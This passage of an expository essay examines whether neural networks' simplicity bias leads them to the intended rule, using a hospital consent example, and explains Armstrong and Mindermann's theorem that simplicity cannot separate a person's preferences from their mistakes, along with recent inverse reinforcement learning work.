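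This finding did not prove that the preference for short descriptions makes networks generalize well, because researchers could not easily change the preference and observe the effect. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) changed it by using ten-layer networks, in which drawing the starting parameters from a wider range weakens the preference. The task had seven yes/no features, giving 128 possible inputs and 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. They trained each network until it was right on 64 of the inputs, then tested it on the other 64.

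About 2 × 10^19 functions fit 64 labels, and a learner that picked one at random did no better than chance. Networks with a strong preference for simple functions did well when the true function was simple. Networks with a weaker preference did significantly worse on the same functions. Both kinds did badly when the true function was very complex.

The weaker preference still made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average one, but it failed because there are so many complex functions. The number of functions with description length K grows roughly as 2^K, so a network that halves a function's probability for each extra bit just cancels this growth. With a slightly weaker preference, the complex functions are together more likely than the simple ones.

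When the preference was strong, the function the networks found most often was typically simpler than the true one. If a network trained on consent has the same tendency, it is more likely to leave out a condition, such as being informed, than to add an extra one.

Mingard and colleagues also trained each network from 1,000 random starting points and found that it arrived at many different functions. Premise 2 therefore needs qualifying, because the bias sets only the odds of each rule, and the random starting point determines which rule a particular network learns. This matters little in practice if the odds overwhelmingly favor one rule. But if they were 60 to 40 between "said yes" and "would approve on reflection", two hospitals with identical records and software could treat their unconscious patients differently.

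An earlier version of *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) cites a comparison across many data sets and architectures which found that, to a first approximation, gradient descent arrives at each function as often as one would by drawing parameters at random and keeping only those that fit the data. If so, the optimizer adds little to the bias already present in the map from parameters to functions.

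Many engineers also use weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at every training step. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, November 2026) proved that small weights and short programs are closely connected in one type of network, a transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly and stores each weight with fixed precision. Let K(f) now be the exact Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, the length of the shortest program that computes it. The smallest weight norm with which the network can compute f, measured in units of the smallest possible weight, approaches K(f) / log₂ K(f) as K(f) grows. A function whose shortest program has about a million bits would need a norm of roughly 52,000. The logarithm appears because the positions of the nonzero weights can also store information, and specifying each position takes a logarithmic number of bits.

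The theorem describes the best network that could exist, and training may not find it. Musat also found that when the weights of ever larger networks of this type are drawn independently at random, either almost none of the networks have a small norm or almost all of them never produce any output. So the theorem does not extend Mingard and colleagues' account to these networks. The theorem also describes a limit, and a rule for consent that takes 40 or 100 bits may be far from that limit.

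### How much data it takes to change the rule

A learner that prefers simple rules does not keep a simple rule at any price. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe the trade-off using the principle of minimum description length. Imagine that the hospital wants to send its verdicts to an insurer that already has the rest of each patient's record. It could first send a rule and then send whatever further information the insurer needs to recover the exact verdicts. A rule that gives the correct verdict a probability p leaves −log₂ p bits to send for that case, which is one bit if p is a half and nothing if p is 1. The best rule is the one that makes the whole message shortest:

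total cost = L(rule) + N × (excess bits per case)

L(rule) is the length of the rule's description, and N is the number of cases. The excess is how many more bits per case the rule needs, on average, than the best possible predictor.

Now compare a short rule A with a longer but more accurate rule B. Writing D for the excess, the two cost the same when

L_A + N × D_A = L_B + N × D_B

Moving the terms with N to one side gives N × (D_A − D_B) = L_B − L_A, so the crossover comes at

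N* = (L_B − L_A) / (D_A − D_B)

With fewer than N* cases, A is cheaper. With more, B is.

In the consent example, suppose, with invented numbers, that "said yes" takes 40 bits to describe and "said yes and was informed" takes 100. Suppose also that the records contain a few misled patients whom the staff labeled "no consent", so that the shorter rule has an excess of 0.02 bits per record and the longer one has none. The longer rule takes 60 more bits to describe, so the crossover comes at 60 / 0.02 = 3,000 records.

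| Records | Cost of "said yes" | Cost of "said yes and was informed" | Cheaper rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 + 20 = 60 bits | 100 bits | said yes |
| 3,000 | 40 + 60 = 100 bits | 100 bits | neither |
| 10,000 | 40 + 200 = 240 bits | 100 bits | said yes and was informed |

If half of all patients said yes, an excess of 0.02 bits corresponds to about one misled patient in every 465 records, or six or seven in the 3,000 records. If there were fewer, treating them as clerical errors would take fewer bits than adding a condition to the rule. The staff could reach the crossover with fewer records by looking for such cases. If one record in twenty described a misled patient, the excess would be about 0.23 bits and the crossover would come at about 256 records.

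In the original version of the example, the records contain no misled patients. Both rules fit every record, so D_A = D_B and there is no crossover. The shorter rule keeps its 60-bit advantage no matter how many records of the same kind are added.

Marty and colleagues tested whether real networks switch rules where the formula predicts. Their networks had to decide whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. In three quarters of the images, high digits were red and low ones green, and in the rest the colors were reversed. The digit's shape always gave the right answer, while color gave it 75% of the time. A network that relied on color would therefore have an excess of about 0.81 bits per image, but color is much easier to learn than shape.

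The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and the researchers trained them on data sets of many sizes. To find out which feature a network used, they tested it on images where only one feature predicted the label. They also shuffled one feature at a time to see how far the network's accuracy fell. Networks trained on few images relied on color, and those trained on many relied on shape.

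In a second version of the task, more data had the opposite effect. The two color schemes were now equally common, so color alone was useless. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels at random, so shape could predict at most 85% of them. They added a pattern to the right-hand edge of each image to show which color scheme applied. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could combine them with color to predict every label, including the flipped ones. With a moderate amount of data the networks relied on shape, but with a lot of data they switched to combining the patterns with color. Increasing the number of patterns delayed the switch, as the formula predicts.

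Hospital records could easily have the same problem. Different staff make different mistakes. If the handwriting or the time of the shift shows who filled in a form, a network with enough records could learn each person's habits. It would then predict the labels better than any rule about consent could, but have a worse grasp of consent.

Across all versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This is impressive, but the predictions relied on measurements from the same kind of network. To estimate a rule's description length, Marty and colleagues trained networks on data where only one feature was informative and added up the excess errors the networks made before learning it. A "simple" rule in this experiment is therefore one that this kind of network learns from few examples. The real networks also shifted gradually from one feature to another,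 whereas the theory predicts a sudden change. In ordinary data, features are rarely so easy to separate.

Marty and colleagues suggest that earlier training on other data works by making some rules easier to learn in the main training. That would explain the cheese experiment, in which training first on documents about affordability or about America changed what a model learned from the same chats. It may also help explain why fine-tuned language models sometimes prefer a broad solution to a narrow one.

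### What counts as simple

The figures of 40 and 100 bits depend on the language in which the rules are written. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest descriptions of a function differ in length by at most a constant that is the same for every function. This is because a program in one language can include a translator for the other, and the constant is the translator's length. A translator can easily take thousands of bits, which hardly matters for a function that takes a billion bits to describe, but the two rules for consent differ by only 60 bits.

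On the hospital forms where "authorized" is a basic term, the two lengths could therefore be reversed. The informed rule would then give a shorter total description of any number of records, whether or not they included misled patients.

Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any probability distribution over rules can be turned into a code. Each rule gets a codeword whose length in bits is about −log₂ of its probability, so the most probable rules have the shortest descriptions. Any preference among rules is therefore a preference for simplicity in some code, and calling a network's bias a simplicity bias tells us little until we know the code.

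The hospital's linear model shows how easily the code can change by accident. Suppose the form records the patient's knowledge of the facts on a scale from −3 to 3, while the other two features remain −1 or +1. Every past patient who consented scored 3 and every other patient scored −3. Gradient descent now ends with weights of 1/11, 3/11 and 1/11, which still fit the records perfectly. Then a patient arrives who understands the operation completely, refuses it, and would still refuse on reflection. The total is (−1 + 9 − 1)/11 = 7/11, so the model classifies this patient as having consented. With the old scale the total was −1/3. Only the units have changed, since the labels are the same in both versions. Engineers normally put features on a common scale before training, which would prevent this particular mistake, but the choice of scale is still part of the bias.

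Each unit in a neural network applies a formula, called the activation function, to its input. The most common is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained new activation functions for particular tasks and compared them with the ReLU. The new functions barely improved image classification, and some closely resembled a smoothed ReLU that engineers already use. They helped a great deal on other tasks, usually because they let the network learn a more complex function. Networks with the new functions learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed value, about ten times as fast as those with the ReLU.

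The improvements extended to tabular data, which consists of rows with a few separate entries, like the hospital's forms. On the 16 such data sets that Teney and colleagues used, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and the new activation functions closed the gap. They attribute the difficulty to the way a small change in a table, such as a different day of the week, can completely change the right answer. Consent is similar, since one false statement from a surgeon can invalidate an otherwise valid agreement. However, the best level of complexity varied across data sets, so the finding does not mean that tables always need complex rules.

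Another of their experiments directly supports premise 2. Each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and during training both predicted the label. Networks with the ReLU activation function relied entirely on the digit. On test images where only the photograph predicted the label, these networks were right 10% of the time, which is chance for ten categories. Networks with a different activation function, trained on the same images, used the photograph much more. A different bias had led to a different rule from the same labels.

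Teney and colleagues could steer the networks only because they had separating cases on which to train the activation functions. These were other images in which just one of the two parts predicted the label. They had already decided which part they wanted the network to use. Even then, the steering was incomplete, and with enough training the networks drifted back toward using the digit.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose to avoid the search for a neutral language by measuring how accessible a rule is to a particular learner, meaning the rule's length given all the information the learner already has. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but "Text of Hamlet" is enough to specify it for a reader who has a copy. They prove that another method can predict better only to the extent that it already contains information about the data. This is a more realistic account of a language model, which has been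 trained on a great deal of text about consent and may need only a few words to specify "informed consent". But it may need just as few to specify "she said yes". The shortest rule depends on what the learner already knows, and it may or may not be the one people meant.

### Is a simpler rule more likely to be right?

A theorem in statistical learning theory supports something like Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer simpler explanations. Many people would cite Occam's razor to justify neural networks' preference for simpler rules, but Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn argue that the theorem does not support that preference.

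The theorem is about the capacity of a whole class of rules, which measures how flexibly the rules in it can fit arbitrary labels. If the capacity is small enough compared with the number of training examples, every rule in the class will probably have nearly the same error rate on new cases from the same source as on the training examples. A class with low capacity is simple in a clear sense, and the theorem is a reason to prefer it.

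The rules in such a class need not be simple themselves. The guarantee would apply unchanged to a small class of extremely complicated rules. Conversely, a class of simple rules can have infinite capacity. Each curve of the form sin(αx) has a very short formula with only one adjustable number, α, yet for certain sets of points, however large, any labeling can be matched by choosing a suitable α.

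A deep network can fit random labels, so its class of rules is far from simple. Researchers instead explain its success by saying that it picks a simple rule from a complex class. An older theorem connects the simplicity of a class to good generalization, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no such theorem for the simplicity of an individual rule. They argue that the word "simplicity" makes a substantive assumption look like a familiar principle.

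One family of results appears to be an exception, because it gives shorter rules better guarantees. Suppose we assign each rule a binary codeword before seeing any labels, and no codeword is the beginning of another. If a rule's codeword is L bits long and the rule fits n randomly drawn examples perfectly, then with 95% confidence its error rate on further cases from the same source is at most about (0.69 L + 3)/n. Musat derives a similar bound from a network's weight norm.

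If both rules fit 3,000 records perfectly, the bound guarantees an error rate of at most 1.0% for the 40-bit "said yes" rule and at most 2.4% for the 100-bit informed rule. Both guarantees can be true even though the rules disagree about every misled patient, because the guarantees only cover patients from the same source as the records, where misled patients are rare or absent. The bound also holds for any code chosen in advance, so if a code gave the informed rule 40 bits and the "said yes" rule 100, the informed rule would have the better guarantee. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that bounds like this are only informative if the rules that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen code, which is itself an assumption about the problem.

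They consider several ways to defend the assumption. One is to suppose that the world is simple. But even if the laws of physics are simple, the correct account of consent may not be, and it is even less certain to be simple in the code of a particular network. Another is that people collect and organize data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. This is plausible for the hospital, where someone designed a form with a few boxes. But then the simple pattern reflects the form's design, and a form without a box for "the surgeon lied" will make the "said yes" rule look better than it is.

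A more modest defense relies on reasons that hold in one area at a time. Robert Batterman and James Woodward, for example, argue that networks succeed with photographs because real images share particular statistical patterns that networks are good at finding. Something similar might be true of people's judgments about values, but that claim would need evidence beyond networks' success with photographs.

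Some researchers think simple solutions are suspect. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a problem that took nature millions of years to solve is unlikely to have a trivial solution, so a system that seems to have found one is probably relying on superficial features. The law of consent gives this view some support, since courts and legislatures have added conditions about fraud, threats and age to what might once have looked like a matter of saying yes. But a complex rule can also be wrong. In the experiment with patterns at the edge of the image, the networks that had learned the more complex rule had stopped using the digit.

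## Preferences and irrationality: what a simplicity prior cannot separate

To apply the rule "would approve on reflection", the hospital has to find out what an unconscious patient wants. The best evidence is usually the patient's past behavior. But people panic, give in to pressure, forget things and miscalculate, so they don't always do what they want. To infer the patient's wishes from their behavior, someone has to decide which actions were mistakes.

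Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone leaves the split between preferences and irrationality completely open, and argued that a preference for simple explanations does not settle it. Labeling all 1,024 cases in the ten-feature example left only one rule, but here the ambiguity remains even if the learner knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

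### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person using three functions:

- A policy π gives the action that the person takes in each situation.
- A reward function R gives each action in each situation a score from −1 to 1. It stands for what the person wants.
- A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy. It covers all of the person's reasoning, including their biases and mistakes.

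A pair (p, R) is compatible with a person's policy π if p(R) = π, meaning that someone who wanted R and planned as p describes would behave exactly as that person does. Each compatible pair is a candidate explanation of the person's behavior.

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward function from behavior. Researchers usually fix the planner in advance by assuming that people choose the best action, or that they mostly do and otherwise make random errors. Armstrong and Mindermann leave the planner open because human errors are often systematic. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Armstrong and Mindermann otherwise make the learner's task as easy as possible by giving it the person's whole policy and the effects of each action. The learner can therefore predict everything the person will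 do, and would learn nothing by watching for longer.

A hypothetical patient, Robin, only ever faces two situations. When a dentist's receptionist phones to offer treatment, Robin accepts. Once in the dentist's chair, Robin refuses. Robin may want the treatment but panic in the chair, or may not want it but find it hard to say no on the phone. If Robin arrives at the hospital unconscious with an infected tooth, the first explanation implies that Robin would approve of treatment on reflection, and the second implies that Robin would not.

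### Every reward function fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives, so that p(R) = π. The theorem's second half is that any planner capable of producing π does so for some reward function. Behavior therefore doesn't narrow down what the person wants, and it barely narrows down how they plan.

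The theorem does not depend on planners that ignore their reward function, which are strange models of a person. Suppose someone faces 1,024 situations with two possible actions in each, and we know every choice they would make. We can mark any set of those choices as mistakes and write a reward function that gives 1 to the chosen action in unmarked situations, 1 to the other action in marked situations, and 0 to everything else. A planner that picks the better action in unmarked situations and the worse one in marked situations reproduces the behavior exactly. There are 2^1,024 ways to place the marks, and each gives a different account of what the person wants.

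The same point can be put in terms of probability. The probability of a policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. Nobody can calculate this without first deciding how likely each planner is. Suppose we think, before meeting Robin, that 20% of people panic in the chair and 5% can't say no on the phone. If we ignore other planners and treat wanting treatment and not wanting it as equally likely, Robin's behavior favors wanting treatment by four to one. That ratio comes entirely from what we assumed about planners.

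A machine that acts on the wrong reward function can do a great deal of harm. The regret of a policy π under a reward function R is

Reg(π, R) = V*_R − V^π_R

where V^π_R is the total reward that π is expected to earn and V*_R is the most that any policy could earn. Let M be the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward function. Then for every policy the machine might follow, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least M/2.

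If the best and worst policies under a reward function R₀ differ in value by M, replacing R₀ with −R₀ swaps them. The machine's regret under R₀ is how far its policy's R₀ value falls below the best, and its regret under −R₀ is how far that same value lies above the worst. The two regrets add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more.

For example, suppose treatment is worth 1 to Robin and going without it is worth −1, or the other way around. A wrong decision has a regret of 2, while a machine that tosses a fair coin has an expected regret of 1 in either case, half the maximum. Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved this bound in 2017 for machines that receive corrupted reward signals. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) said that the bound needed little new work and that the important contribution was the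 argument about simplicity.

### Three degenerate explanations of Robin

The usual response to a result like this is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here because some of the simplest explanations are useless. These explanations, which they call degenerate pairs, can be built mechanically from the policy without any insight into the person.

The first combines the indifferent planner p_π, which always returns π, with a reward function that is zero everywhere. On this account, Robin wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.

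Another pair combines the greedy planner p_g, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with the reward function R_π, which gives 1 to whatever action Robin takes and 0 to the rest. Under this pair, Robin always does what Robin wants, and so never makes a mistake.

The last is a double negation. For any planner p, Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so −p(R) = p(−R). The planner −p_g therefore picks the action with the lowest score. Paired with −R_π, it describes Robin as wanting to do the opposite of everything Robin does and failing every time.

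The table shows the check for these pairs and the two ordinary explanations. Each cell in the middle columns gives the score for accepting, then the score for refusing.

| Explanation | Scores on the phone | Scores in the chair | How the planner chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | ignores the scores | accept, refuse |
| Greedy planner, R_π | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | highest in both | accept, refuse |
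| Anti-greedy planner, −R_π | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | lowest in both | accept, refuse |
| Panics, wants treatment | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | highest on the phone, lowest in the chair | accept, refuse |
| Can't say no, wants to avoid treatment | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | lowest on the phone, highest in the chair | accept, refuse |

The two ordinary explanations are negatives of each other. The last row has the scores from the row above with the signs changed, and its planner picks the lowest score wherever the other planner picks the highest. So negating both parts of a sensible explanation can produce another sensible one, which a thoughtful friend of Robin's might defend.

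Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example from poker. Alice holds two kings, which give her a full house, and only one possible hand of Bob's could beat it. She calls rather than folds, perhaps because she wants Bob's money and thinks the odds are in her favor. But she might instead want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think from his confident manner that he has the winning hand. The reward functions for these two motives are exact negatives of each other here.

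### What the complexity argument proves

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K(π) for the policy and K(p, R) for a pair. Some steps in their argument are more secure than others.

1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy by running the planner on the reward function. This takes a very short program, so K(π) is at most slightly more than K(p, R), for every compatible pair.
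2. Anyone who has the policy can build the three degenerate pairs with a few more instructions. "Always return π" is one such instruction, and picking the highest score takes a short loop.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair, whatever that pair is.
4. Changing the sign of both parts of a pair also takes only a few instructions, and doing it again restores the original. So K(p, R) and K(−p, −R) are always close.
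5. The pair that people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove steps 3 and 4 for any language in which these operations add at most a constant c bits, and they call the language reasonable if c is small. They can't prove that every language worth using is reasonable, and a language could be rigged to describe the intended pair with a single symbol. But the assumption is mild, because ordinary programming languages handle these operations easily.

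Step 5 is a conjecture, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. They cannot state it precisely because no one has formally defined a reasonable pair.

Without step 5, the degenerate pairs pose much less of a problem. If one of them is 30 bits longer than the intended pair, a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit makes it about a billion times less likely, so a pair can be close to the simplest and still be very unlikely. The NeurIPS reviewer of an earlier draft similarly complained that the number of pairs within the allowed margin grows exponentially with the constant, and that the draft put no upper limit on the constant.

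Step 4 doesn't need the conjecture. "Find the highest score" and "find the lowest score" are equally short instructions, and a reward function takes about as many bits to write as its negative. If the intended explanation of a person is that they seek health, friendship and money with moderate skill, its negative is that they seek illness, loneliness and poverty and almost always fail. Which of the two is a few bits shorter depends on details of the language. Observation will never correct the result, because the two explanations make the same predictions.

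Other definitions of simplicity don't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann consider adding a penalty for running time, which could count against the greedy pair because its planner has to work out the person's policy again for every action it compares. But the indifferent planner computes the policy only once, and the other two degenerate pairs are nearly as fast as the policy if the planner can read the reward function's program and take a shortcut. Penalizing only the planner's complexity or only the reward function's doesn't work either, because each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but not an explanation that uses the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

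### Is the intended explanation the simplest?

The most serious objection to the argument concerns step 5. Critics have pointed out that the intended pair could be extremely complex and still be the simplest way to generate the behavior. Human behavior is complex too, and perhaps the shortest program that produces it represents what the person wants and then plans, with the person's usual biases. In that case, every degenerate pair would have to contain that program and add something to it. Steps 1 to 4 are consistent with this possibility.

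Armstrong and Mindermann offer three reasons for believing step 5. First, the intended pair contains a huge amount of detail about biases, such as why the social security digits seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Second, judgments about rationality vary between cultures and even within one person, so choosing a pair adds information that the behavior doesn't contain. Third, philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to extract preferences from behavior for a very long time without finding one.

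The first reason shows only that the intended pair is complex, which the critics accept. The third is weak evidence, because nobody has written the shortest program for a person's behavior either. The second is more relevant, and Armstrong later based a shorter version of the argument on it. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* holds that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than their full policy does.

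It helps to separate the quantities involved. Anyone who has the intended pair can work out both the policy and which actions were mistakes. So, apart from small terms,

K(p, R) ≥ K(π) + K(mistakes | π)

where the last term is the number of extra bits needed to list the mistakes, given the shortest program for the policy. A degenerate pair costs about K(π) + c. If listing the mistakes takes many more than c bits, the degenerate pair is simpler and step 5 is true. If the shortest program for the behavior already separates wants from mistakes in an obvious way, the last term is close to zero and the critics could be right.

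Which is more likely depends on how human brains work. If a brain stored its wants in one place and had a separate planning system that used them, the split would be easy to find. But brains probably aren't organized this way. Armstrong points out in *Learning human preferences* (2020) that they often reuse machinery, as when moral feelings about purity draw on disgust. The shortest description of such a brain might have dozens of parts, none of them clearly a want or a bias. People would then have to argue about which parts a helpful machine should respect and which it should correct. The critics' most prominent argument therefore leaves step 5 unproved, but it gives little reason to expect that simplicity will find what people want.

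Simplicity can seem to reveal what a person wants when we compare only explanations that assume he is a roughly competent planner. For example, suppose a man says that he cares about the poor but gives little, gives only when others are watching, and never checks whether his gifts do any good. We could explain this by genuine concern and a separate excuse for each fact, but it is simpler to suppose that he wants to look generous. Many people would conclude that he does, without considering that he might want to look selfish and keep failing. That explanation fits his behavior equally well, but it assumes he is a bad planner.

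### Why the ambiguity is harmless in physics

The critics also argue that this reasoning would prove too much. If degenerate pairs show that Occam's razor can't find people's preferences, they should also show that it can't find the laws of physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, much as Armstrong and Mindermann combine a planner with a reward function. Laws and initial conditions can form degenerate pairs too. The initial conditions could be empty, with a single law stating that everything in history happens as it does, or they could contain all of history, with laws that do nothing.

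One reply is that physics often needs only predictions. Armstrong illustrates this in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* with a theory he calls Angel General Relativity, in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as Einstein's equations require. No experiment could favor Einstein's theory over this one. Occam's razor does, but the choice makes no practical difference, because engineers who believed in the angels would build the same satellites.

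Explanations of people are different, because a machine might act on more than their predictions. Suppose someone drinks coffee every morning. They may like it, or they may prefer to drink less but be unable to wake up without it. Both explanations predict the same behavior, but a helpful machine would make more coffee in the first case and help them give it up in the second. A commenter on Armstrong's essay gives another example. Most people avoid heroin, but if they tried it they would probably behave as though they wanted it. A machine could conclude that they already want heroin and are mistaken to avoid it.

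Choosing between theories that make identical predictions is harmless only when nothing anyone values depends on the difference between them. For example, if two theories disagreed about angels but agreed about everything observable, a person who wanted to protect angels would still act differently depending on which one they believed. Theories of what people want usually differ in ways that someone cares about.

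The critics reply that physicists also ask what would have happened if things had been different, and the degenerate pairs fail at this. If the only law is that history happens as it did, publishing nuclear launch codes would have changed nothing. A useful physics has to separate laws from conditions, just as a useful account of a person has to separate planning from wants.

This answer makes the two cases more alike, but they still differ. The same laws apply to a vast number of events, and experimenters can set up new conditions to test them. A law that only listed past events would need rewriting after each experiment. Armstrong and Mindermann's learner, in contrast, sees one planner applied to one reward function. It can watch Robin in other situations, but it can't change what Robin wants and observe how Robin's planner responds.

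We can sometimes get close to such an experiment by giving people a goal. For example, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a study of professional tennis players which assumes that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With the reward function fixed, the researchers could use the serves to infer what the players believed about their chances. The assumption is reasonable for professionals, but the serves do not prove it. A player who cared more about entertaining the crowd could serve in the same way without making any mistakes.

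### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call an assumption like this one normative. A normative assumption is about what counts as a preference or a mistake, and observation alone cannot supply it. Two examples are "tennis professionals want to win" and "people are at least somewhat better at getting what they want than at avoiding it". The second would rule out the explanation that people seek illness and poverty and almost always fail.

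People make these assumptions all the time without noticing. Most of us would agree that someone who sets an alarm and sleeps through it wanted to get up. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that, because the theorem applies to human learners as well as machines, people who agree in this way must share assumptions beyond simplicity and what they have observed. They connect this to David Hume's view that no description of how things are can by itself establish how they ought to be.

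Evidence about how a person reaches a decision could reduce the ambiguity. In the poker example, a program for Alice might calculate the odds from her cards and call if she is likely to win. Another might estimate her chances from Bob's manner and call if she is likely to lose. Anyone who could read either program would probably know what she wanted. But Armstrong and Mindermann note that this depends on the program's labels meaning what they appear to mean, and human brains have no such labels.

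The need for normative assumptions also makes manipulation harder to define. If an advertisement leads people to buy a product, it may have informed them about something they wanted, or it may have made them act against their wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann's formalism can express the difference, because manipulation puts people in situations where their behavior has high regret under their own reward function, but someone first has to specify that reward function. A system that assumed people always act on their wishes would count purchases caused by manipulation as satisfied preferences.

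### Recent work on imperfect behavior

Even a flawless planner leaves some doubt about what it wants. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that an expert's behavior identifies a reward function only up to a term that depends on the situation. Rawat and Rust give the family of alternatives as

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ_s′ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

Here r is the true reward function, β is the weight given to the next step, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′, and h is any function of the situation. (This p is a probability, not a planner.) The person gains h on entering a situation and loses it on leaving, so the extra terms cancel over time and do not affect any choice.

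More observation can resolve most of this if we know what kind of planner the person is. If the world responded differently to the person's actions, the deposits would no longer cancel, and the alternatives would predict different behavior. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that, for a known kind of planner, watching the same person in two sufficiently different environments can identify the reward function up to a constant. If the kind of planner is unknown, observing someone in a new environment only shows more of their policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann's learner already has the full policy.

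Rawat and Rust also describe a pair closely related to the greedy one. In a common economic model, people choose each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value. The reward function log π(a | s), the logarithm of how often the person takes action a in situation s, then fits any behavior perfectly, but only by restating it. If Robin accepts on 90% of phone calls, accepting gets a reward of log 0.9, about −0.11, and refusing gets log 0.1, about −2.30. Taking exponentials of these rewards gives back 90% and 10%.

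Assuming that people plan competently works well for some purposes. Rawat and Rust report that researchers inferred travelers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to improve the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24%. Most people are reasonably good at finding their way home, but they are much worse at chess, where computers beat everyone. A learner that assumed perfect play would conclude that the losing players had wanted to lose. Rawat and Rust say that relatively little work has yet been done on inferring rewards from people whose rationality is limited.

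Researchers in 2026 were still mostly supplying the missing assumption from outside. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) extends the task to several players at once, and relies on some of them playing approximately optimally. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, go further and do not require any of the people observed to be close to optimal. Instead, the learner receives an upper limit ε on how far each person falls short of the best possible total reward. It keeps every reward function that respects all the limits:

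best possible total under r − person k's total under r ≤ ε_k, for every person k

Adding people can only shrink this set. Kim and colleagues proved that it can shrink to the right reward functions even if everyone observed makes serious mistakes, as long as their mistakes differ enough and the limits are accurate. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each simulated demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They scored each inferred reward function by how suboptimal it made the truly best route appear. The average score fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. A standard method that fits one reward function to all the behavior barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550.

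They also trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems that required five tools, using demonstrators who each knew only one tool. With all five demonstrators, the model scored the fully correct answer above a nearly correct one about 75% of the time. The standard method averaged 32%, which is worse than chance.

These are good results for a hard problem, but they do not contradict the theorem. The limits are normative assumptions expressed as numbers. In Robin's case, a limit that allows no mistakes excludes both ordinary explanations and leaves the one in which Robin wants to accept on the phone and refuse in the chair. A limit that allows one mistake in two choices permits both ordinary explanations. Adding a second patient, who accepts in both situations and never makes mistakes, would favor the explanation that Robin wants treatment, but only if we assume that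 the two patients want the same thing. Kim and colleagues measure all their demonstrators against one true reward function, which makes sense for portals and arithmetic but less so for patients. They acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice and suggest tuning them, which requires some other way to tell whether the results are good.

### What this means for premise 3

The theorem supports premise 3 by showing that even complete data and a perfect implementation of Occam's razor would not guarantee the intended answer about what a person wants. Refuting the premise here would require showing that step 5 is false and finding a reason why simplicity should favor the intended explanation over its negative.

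The support is limited, though, because the theorem is about learners that explain people using planners and reward functions, and a trained network need not do this. If the hospital only wants to predict whether its staff would say that Robin wanted treatment, the network can learn from their past statements without separating Robin's wishes from Robin's mistakes, because the staff have already done so using their own normative assumptions. The remaining difficulties are the usual ones in predicting human judgments.

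The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we treat things as having beliefs and desires because it helps us predict what they will do. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong is interested in treating people as having preferences so that we can satisfy them, which takes more than good predictions. A network that imitates the staff can avoid the problem until someone asks it to do better than the staff, for example by finding patients whose wishes the staff have misread. It then needs its own way to tell a wish from a mistake.

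Language models are trained on a lot of text about wishes and mistakes, including novels, psychology papers and people's explanations of their own behavior. Armstrong argues in *Learning human preferences* that this text doesn't supply the missing assumptions, because everything people write is also behavior. A learner can treat "I wish I drank less coffee" as evidence about what the writer wants, or just as something people tend to write. A learner trained only to predict the text doesn't need to decide between these.

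Armstrong describes two ways this could turn out. In the optimistic one, a few labeled examples, such as "anchoring on irrelevant numbers is a bias", are enough for the learner to grasp what people mean by a preference. It can then read the rest of human writing as evidence about preferences, much as a person would. In the pessimistic one, preferences and biases are too mixed up for a few examples to separate them. Armstrong thinks anchoring is formally very similar to a taste, and quite unlike racial bias or hindsight bias. A learner might then sort the examples correctly but make serious errors on anything unfamiliar. A more intelligent learner would not necessarily do better, since the categories may not be well defined.

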